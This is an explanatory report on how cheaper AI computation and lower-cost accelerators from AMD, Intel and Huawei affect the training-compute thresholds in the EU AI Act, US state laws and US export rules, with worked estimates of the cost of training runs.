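# How cheap second-tier AI chips and falling computing prices affect compute thresholds in regulation

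## What is a compute threshold, and which rules use one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. These thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while the model learns from data. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Laws in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. US officials use a related limit, on the speed of individual chips, to decide which chips a company needs a licence to sell to countries such as China.

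Computation keeps getting cheaper, and several chipmakers now compete with Nvidia, the market leader, partly on price. The effect on a rule depends on what the rule measures. More developers can afford to reach a limit set in operations, but fewer training runs cost enough to reach one set in dollars. Buyers who cannot get the fastest chips may be able to get the same computing power by combining slower ones.

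### Counting the operations

Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind Nvidia sells, but Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows decimals. FLOP measures the total work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

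*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Real runs need more chip-weeks because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. At 50% utilisation, ten thousand A100s would need between ten and eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

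That calculation is one of two methods in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilisation. The other method needs no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens,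 which gives 6 × (6 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The shortcut suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

Neither method includes a chip's price or vendor, so an operation on a cheap chip counts the same as one on an expensive chip. The European Commission also tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision (the number of bits in each number). Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform roughly twice as many operations in the same chip-hours and reach the threshold for about half the money.

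### Why regulators chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to single out a small number of potentially dangerous models without testing every model on the market. The argument for using compute to do this starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute, parameters and data. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Each link in this argument is less reliable than the one before. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

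The practical advantages are easier to defend. Developers have to reserve chips well ahead of a large run, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists or count its users until it is released. Outsiders can check compute too, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's methods. Heim and Koessler argue that staying under the threshold by cutting compute is unattractive because it generally produces a weaker model. Compute also costs money in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

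Compute thresholds protect small developers only as long as 10^25 or 10^26 operations cost more than those developers can pay, so this is the part of the case for thresholds that depends directly on prices. The link between compute and capability depends on training methods, and it weakens as researchers learn to get the same performance from less compute.

Heim and Koessler wrote partly in reply to Hooker (2024), who had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and suggested that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They concede that the proxy is imperfect, so they would use a threshold only to alert the regulator to a model and require the developer to examine it. They argue that the choice of safeguards should depend on the results of that examination.

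### Five kinds of trigger

Lawmakers have also measured things other than operations. The table lists the main alternatives and each rule's status in December 2026.

| Trigger | Rule and limit | Operations counted | Legal effect | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | EU AI Act: more than 10^25 | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, generation of private synthetic data | Presumption of "systemic risk"; notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In application since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
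| Operations | California SB 53: more than 10^26 | Pre-training plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Operations | New York RAISE Act: more than 10^26 | As in California | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
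| Operations | Illinois SB 315: more than 10^26 | As in California | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Dollars | California SB 1047: training compute worth more than $100 million, and more than 10^26 operations | Initial training, with a separate limit for fine-tuning | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
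| Chip speed | US export rules: total processing performance of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for some chips | None; the measure is peak speed | Exporter needs a licence for China and other listed destinations | In force, with repeated amendments |
| Cluster speed | US Executive Order 14110: 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | None; the measure is peak speed | Owner reports the cluster to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
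| Company revenue | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: more than $500 million a year, for developers already over 10^26 | As for each law's operations limit | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; yearly outside audit in Illinois | As for each law above |

In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It expects the capabilities of the most advanced models to rise over time, which will raise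 the standard for "high-impact capabilities", but the threshold will stay at 10^25 until someone changes it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The three state laws define the models they cover in materially identical terms, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Their compute threshold is ten times the European one. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes a little over a year and a half.

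The laws also differ in what they count. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute from a database of AI legislation, counts integer as well as floating-point operations. It includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer adds. The European count also includes any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, and it extends to the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer has one model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten for private use in training, the compute behind all 100 counts. The European count excludes compute spent on safety evaluations or failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then distils into a smaller one, so a capable model can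 have a modest official total. Developers' estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith record a run that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations as 9.5 × 10^24.

Heim and Koessler favored counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of, but it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, including fine-tuning in the count reflects very little of the improvement. Counting compute used after pre-training matters more if developers spend a large share of their budgets on reinforcement learning, and in that case the legislators' broader definition looks like the safer choice.

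In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Dollars, revenue and speed

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that met two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $100 million of compute at average cloud prices. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two thresholds, before lawmakers aligned it with California's SB 53. An Illinois bill used only a dollar threshold, defining a developer as anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million of compute at prevailing cloud prices. None of the three states' current laws has a threshold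 based on cloud prices, which would have exempted larger training runs as those prices fell.

The remaining dollar threshold is for revenue. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) reserves the heavier duties for developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and California and Illinois do the same. This threshold applies only to developers already above the operations limit, so a company with billions in revenue but no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws. A start-up with a model above 10^26 but revenue below the threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but need not write a safety framework.

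Export rules apply to hardware, before any model is trained. They measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed a chip gains by working on shorter numbers. The EU's count of training compute doesn't adjust for bit length.

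Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set one compute threshold for models, at 10^26 operations, and another for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks at half their peak speed. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A new order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models but named no compute figure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

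### Second-tier accelerators

A second-tier AI chip comes from a vendor that trails the market leader in performance, software or sales and competes partly on price or availability. AMD's Instinct, Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend chips all fit this definition. Google's TPUs are harder to classify because Google trains its own Gemini models on them.

"Second-tier" describes a chip's position in the market, and a second-tier chip can perform very well. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second compared with 989 trillion. Its TPP is therefore around 20,900, and the 4,800 limit applies to it as it does to Nvidia's products. How much computing buyers get for their money from such chips depends on software, networking and utilisation as well as peak speed.

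### Two meanings of erosion

People who say that cheaper computing erodes a threshold may mean either of two failures. One is that the rule covers too many developers. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross Europe's lower threshold within months. As prices fall, more of the developers above a threshold will be the smaller ones that legislators meant to spare. California's legislature, for example, said in its findings for SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

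A threshold can also fail by missing dangerous models. Better training methods make a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations more capable, and they can give models below the threshold dangerous abilities that used to require training compute above it. Cheaper hardware does not make such a model more capable, but it lets more people train one. California's legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A limit on chip speed fails in a similar way when a buyer gathers enough slower chips to do the work of the restricted ones.

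Raising a compute threshold eases the burden on small developers but lets more capable models through unexamined, and lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise it and reasons to lower it, and conclude that the right direction is not obvious.

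## How fast has the price of AI computation fallen?

For developers who buy chips, the price of a given amount of computing speed has fallen by between a quarter and a third a year over the long run. Rents for Nvidia's H100 also fell until late 2025, but then rose through most of 2026, by close to 60% in a year on one measure.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its price. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted an exponential trend and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. Earlier estimates of the time for a tenfold gain had ranged from 5 years to nearly 15. The new data also ruled out a 25-fold gain in price-performance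 every five years, the rate predicted by "Huang's law", which is named after Nvidia's chief executive.

Computation per dollar doubled faster, every 2.07 years, for GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning. That figure comes from only 26 chips, and its 95% interval (1.54 to 3.13 years) contains the result for all GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the rate was faster only because AI labs had moved to better chips over time, and they considered about 2.5 years the more reliable figure.

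In 2026, Epoch AI estimated a faster decline in price. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total peak performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

| Epoch AI estimate | Chips covered | Measure of speed | Time to double | Time to rise tenfold |
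|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all GPUs | 470 models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.46 years | 8.2 years |
| 2022, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 models | 32-bit operations | 2.07 years | 6.9 years |
| 2022, best value in each month | 57 models | 32-bit operations | 2.95 years | 9.8 years |
| 2022, GPUs with 16-bit data | 91 models | 16-bit operations | 2.30 years | 7.6 years |
| 2026, chips actually bought | 24 models, 2023–2025 | Operations × bit length | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |

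A large part of the gap comes from what the two studies average. In the 2022 study a GPU that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a bestseller. In the 2026 estimate each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so the trend follows buyers as they move to a new generation. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent about $32 billion of a total of $60 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much, but it made up less than 3% of spending and barely moved the average. (Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.)

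The 2022 study took its prices from the two older datasets, whereas for the newer estimate Epoch AI tried to work out what customers actually paid, using reported transactions, order values and executives' statements. It puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Most other chips have a single price for all years, so the series misses later discounts.

The estimates also differ in how they treat the precision of the arithmetic. The 2022 study and the chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) both measure speed on 32-bit numbers. According to the chart's notes, modern training mostly uses shorter numbers and runs faster. This mattered little before 2021, because the trends for 16-bit and 32-bit speed were statistically indistinguishable. The 2026 estimate uses TPP, the measure from the US export rules, which doesn't rate a chip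 higher for working faster on shorter numbers. The EU's count makes no such adjustment, so for a developer switching to shorter numbers, the price of an operation as the EU counts it has fallen faster than Epoch AI's figure of 49%.

The 49% figure covers only twelve quarters and one big change of chip generation. Price-performance grew by just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The higher rate may last, but it is too early to tell from the data whether the next generation will bring a similar jump. For planning over a decade, the older doubling time of about 2.5 years has the advantage of being based on a much longer record, though that record comes from chips that AI developers no longer use.

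None of these series includes electricity, cooling or buildings, and the 2026 one covers only the accelerator, not the server around it. All of them use peak speed and do not adjust for utilisation.

### Rents for the H100 and its successors

Many developers rent AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023, and the table gives some of the prices listed with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index is a weighted average of prices across the cloud market. The last column gives the range that covers the middle half of the prices customers agreed to for one-year contracts.

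| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contracts, per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
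| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

Prices fell because new cloud companies needed customers for their chips and undercut each other, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates mostly unchanged, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm. Most people in the industry expected the H100 to get much cheaper still once Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell does the same work at lower cost.

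Instead, the price of a one-year contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes this first to demand, as the use of openly released models and AI agents grew quickly. Agents run many steps for each task and use far more computation than a chatbot. Supply then tightened because contract prices for server memory reached roughly four to five times their level of a year before, and server makers raised their own prices by even more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected good enough returns. Chip factories were also short of capacity for the most advanced processors and for the fast memory that sits beside them. Meanwhile, AI labs kept their H100s, in some cases renewing contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years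 earlier.

The composite index hardly moved during those months, but it is a poor guide to the market in that period. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices for on-demand rental, where a customer pays by the hour with no commitment. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the posted prices change. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so the index's $2.80 partly reflected prices at which nobody could rent.

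Rental prices for newer chips rose more sharply. The investor Tunguz cites an index from the data company Ornn in which the price of an hour on a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

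Advertised H100 rental prices were still well above what customers paid that month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74, from an index of smaller cloud companies, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. By late November, H100 rents were up nearly 60% on the year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Some analysts cited in that article attribute the rise to tighter credit as well as demand.

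In November, SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% fall in contract rents for the B300 and GB300, the newest Blackwell chips, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to supply. For most of 2026, the big labs and cloud companies had taken nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, leaving little for anyone who wanted a shorter one. By November, Nvidia's partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. New US export rules had also left about 300 megawatts, originally meant for overseas customers, without customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that unsold servers were accumulating too.

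EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper to rent, while large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive each month. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in saying this, but the company's prices partly fit his claim. It had cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

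The price per token of using a finished model fell steeply in 2026 while GPU rents went up (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower token prices are therefore not evidence that training has become cheap.

### What 10^26 operations cost

To turn a rent into the cost of a training run, one needs the number of chip-hours:

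chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion of its peak 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth of the hours and costs $14 million.

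The table repeats the calculation for other prices and chips, assuming 40% utilisation throughout. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and both chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip and arithmetic | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 70 million | $119 million | $12 million |
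| H100, 16-bit | $2.00 (baseline) | 70 million | $140 million | $14 million |
| H100, 16-bit | $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 70 million | $192 million | $19 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 35 million | $96 million | $10 million |
| H100, 16-bit | $4.50 (Nebius, on demand, October 2026) | 70 million | $316 million | $32 million |
| B200, 16-bit | $8.50 (Nebius, on demand, October 2026) | 31 million | $262 million | $26 million |
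| B200, 8-bit | $8.50 (Nebius, on demand, October 2026) | 15 million | $131 million | $13 million |

The two Nebius prices give the fairest comparison between generations because they come from the same seller in the same month. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but rents for 1.9 times as much, so switching cuts the cost of a given amount of computation by only about 17%. The cloud company keeps most of the benefit of the better chip, at least while chips are scarce. A developer who paid SpaceX's price of $10 to $12 per chip-hour for Blackwell chips would spend roughly $310 million to $370 million on 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

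In theory, moving to 8-bit arithmetic saves more than changing chips. The actual saving is likely to be smaller, because developers usually keep some of the calculation in numbers with more bits to stop errors building up, and because faster arithmetic leaves a chip waiting on memory and networking for more of the time. If the switch cut utilisation on the H100 from 40% to 30%, the 8-bit run at $2.74 would cost $128 million instead of $96 million, which is still a third less than the 16-bit run.

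Utilisation matters just as much in the baseline case. The $140 million cost rises to $187 million at 30% utilisation and falls to $112 million at 50%. That spread is about as wide as the whole movement in one-year H100 contract prices between October 2025 and October 2026. A skilled engineering team can therefore save as much by raising utilisation as it would from a year of favourable rental prices.

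The number of chips a developer needs affects which market it has to rent in. On 5,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than a year and a half at 40% utilisation, and even on 5,000 B200s it would take over eight months. Few developers would wait that long, so a run at the American threshold requires a large cluster, and Musk says rents for those were still rising in November. A run of 10^25 operations would take under four weeks on 5,000 B200s, so developers near the European threshold are better placed to gain from the recent price cuts, provided the cheaper clusters have networks fast enough for training. Musk says the clusters getting cheaper are mostly for customers who don't need fast networks.

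Companies that own their chips face different costs. An H100 bought for $26,000 and kept busy for four years costs about 74 cents an hour, or $52 million for 10^26 operations. This excludes servers, networking, electricity, buildings and interest, and a chip that sits idle part of the time costs more per hour of work. But a company that bought its chips in 2025 didn't pay more for them when rental prices rose in 2026. Epoch AI's purchase-price trend is more relevant to such a company, while a start-up without its own data centre has to pay rental prices.

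These sums cover only the operations in the final run. A developer also pays for staff, data, and the experiments and failed runs that come before it.

### The largest runs

The figures so far are for a training run of fixed size, but the biggest developers have spent the savings, and much more, on bigger runs. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.6-fold a year between 2010 and early 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data. The largest training run in that dataset was for xAI's Grok 3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. With the baseline figures above, that is 323 million H100-hours, or about $650 million at $2 an hour. xAI trained the model in its own data centre, so this is an estimate of what renting the computation would have cost, not of what xAI paid.

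If the compute used in training runs grows 4.6-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the cost of a run that keeps pace roughly triples annually. With Heim and Koessler's slightly lower estimate of fourfold growth, it rises about 2.7-fold. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million today and prices keep falling at this rate, the same run would cost about $42 million in three years. A developer who started with that run and kept up with 4.6-fold annual growth would by then be using nearly a hundred times as many operations, at a cost of about $4 billion.

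Neither trend is certain to continue. The data on training compute end in early 2025, few companies can triple their spending every year for long, and chip rents rose in 2026. But if computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI estimates, growth in training compute would have to slow a great deal, to about 49% a year or less, before the largest runs stopped getting more expensive.

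## Do cheaper chips from second-tier vendors make training cheaper?

Cheaper chips can make training cheaper. AMD's MI355X rented for about 40% less than Nvidia's B200 in July 2026, and in June it came within a few percent of the B200's speed on small training tests. Much less evidence exists for runs near the legal thresholds, where slow networks, crashes and immature software can cancel out the savings. Developers have also trained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but only after a great deal of engineering.

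### Prices and specifications

The table compares two Nvidia chips with three rivals. The speeds are the vendors' own ratings, in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory | Rated power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 700 W | $2.74 an hour (transactions, October 2026) |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 192 GB | 1,000 W | $7.80 an hour (on demand, July 2026) |
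| AMD MI355X | 5,000 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | $4.71 an hour (on demand, July 2026) |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 128 GB | 900 W | About $15,600 to buy (list price, 2024) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | – | – |

The July rents come from Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) and are averages across four cloud providers. The gap is smaller for companies that own their chips. SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of owning an MI355X at $1.48 an hour, 24% less than the $1.95 for a B200.

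Intel's Gaudi 3 had the lowest price for its speed. At its 2024 list price, it offered more than three times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100 at Epoch AI's estimated price of $28,000. Intel still missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales that year, and its chief executive partly blamed software that was hard to use.

Alibaba, another Chinese chip designer, has an accelerator called the PPU with 96 GB of memory and a rated power of 400 watts, according to a Chinese state television report from September 2025. Huawei is much further along in selling large systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", large groups of tightly linked Ascend 910C chips, by September 2026. A full supernode holds 384 chips, so the total could be close to 400,000, though that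 includes deployments from earlier years. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei also began renting out clusters of its newer Ascend 950 in China on September 30 and was due to offer them in other countries two months later.

AMD's next chip, the MI455X, is faster on paper than Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, and has more memory. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) lists its peak 8-bit speed as 20,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 17,500 for Rubin, and its memory as 432 GB, compared with 288 GB. The MI455X is also the first AMD chip to come in racks of 72 with a switched network, which lets any two chips exchange data at full speed. Nvidia has sold racks like this since its Blackwell generation.

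### From hourly price to delivered cost

A chip with a lower hourly price saves money only if its utilisation isn't too much lower as well. Suppose two chips have the same peak speed and one rents for 60% of the other's price. If the expensive chip runs at 40% utilisation, the cheap one costs the same per operation at 24% utilisation, which is 60% of 40%. Below 24%, the cheap chip costs more per operation.

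The July rents are almost exactly in that ratio. The MI355X also has a slightly higher peak speed (about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for the B200), so its break-even point is a little lower, at about 22%.

| Chip and hourly price | Utilisation | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, $7.80 | 40% | $24 million | $241 million |
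| MI355X, $4.71 | 40% | $13 million | $131 million |
| MI355X, $4.71 | 30% | $17 million | $174 million |
| MI355X, $4.71 | 22% | $24 million | $238 million |
| MI355X, $4.71 | 15% | $35 million | $349 million |

Networking is one reason utilisation can differ this much, since chips often wait for each other's results. In a server with eight H100s, any two chips can exchange data at 450 gigabytes a second. AMD's rival MI300X has nearly the same total bandwidth, but splits it into seven links of 64 gigabytes a second, one to each of the other chips. An MI300X reaches full speed only when it sends to all seven at once, so software written for Nvidia's layout runs slowly on it.

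Software also determines how well each chip performs. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, includes libraries that already use a fast method for most calculations. On a less mature platform, engineers have to find fast methods themselves or accept lower speeds.

Crashes and restarts also make training more expensive. A run that loses a tenth of its time to them costs 11% more per useful operation, which would raise the cost of 10^26 operations on MI355Xs at 30% utilisation from $174 million to $193 million. Electricity matters less. The MI355X uses 400 watts more than the B200, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs an extra 4 cents an hour, compared with a rental price of $4.71 an hour.

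Whether switching to cheaper chips saves money after paying engineers depends on the size of the run. If a developer needs 20 engineers for a year to move its training software to AMD, at $500,000 each, the move costs $10 million. At equal utilisation, that is nearly all of the $11 million saved on a run of 10^25 operations, but only about a tenth of the saving on a run of 10^26. Cheaper chips are therefore most useful to developers who train very large models or train often. A small company making its first run at the European threshold could easily lose money by switching.

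AI agents may reduce this cost. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's software for running models working on AMD hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. *ForgeTrain*, a paper from September 2026, measures AI-built training software on both H100s and Ascend chips. The models in the Ascend tests had only 130 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Ant Group's 20% saving

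*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) provides one of the few direct cost comparisons. The Ling Team, part of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on five kinds of accelerator. The team estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on the fastest chip and 5.08 million yuan on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%.

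The table gives the speeds and prices from the paper. The last column divides one by the other.

| Device | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for each 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7.00 | 1.89 |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.50 | 3.75 |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10.00 | 3.21 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.50 | 2.78 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 3.84 |

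The devices are unnamed in the table, but D matches the H100 in speed and memory, and C matches the A100. D costs the most per hour, but only A costs less per unit of speed. A developer who chose B or E for the lower hourly price would pay over a third more than on D for the same peak speed.

Device A is 32% cheaper than D on this measure, but the saving in training was only 20%. Ling-Plus uses 28.8 billion parameters for each token, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. The paper's prices then imply utilisation of about 21% for D, and about 18% for the cheaper system if it consisted entirely of device A.

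The saving also depends on arithmetic precision. D can train with 8-bit numbers and A cannot, so a team that used 8-bit arithmetic to cut D's costs by more than 20% would have no reason to switch. The 20% saving covers only computing costs. Ant Group's engineers also built their own tools to find faults and move work between platforms, and found that tiny differences in precision between chips could build up over a long run until the results diverged noticeably.

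Ling-Plus trained on 9 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a sixth of the European threshold.

### AMD's training record

*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports on five months of tests in which SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second out of a rated 1,307 trillion, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion out of 989 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic, the MI300X reached 990 trillion and the H100 1,280 trillion. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, so the MI300X would have had to cost 14% less than the H100 to give the same performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, and 23% less in 8-bit, before counting any losses from the network.

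On two servers, the H100 trained models 10% to 25% faster than AMD's chip, and its lead grew with more servers. In a test with 32 chips, AMD's network ran at half the speed of Nvidia's for the message sizes that training uses. AMD's network also accounted for nearly 40% of the saving from choosing AMD for a cluster of 16,000 chips.

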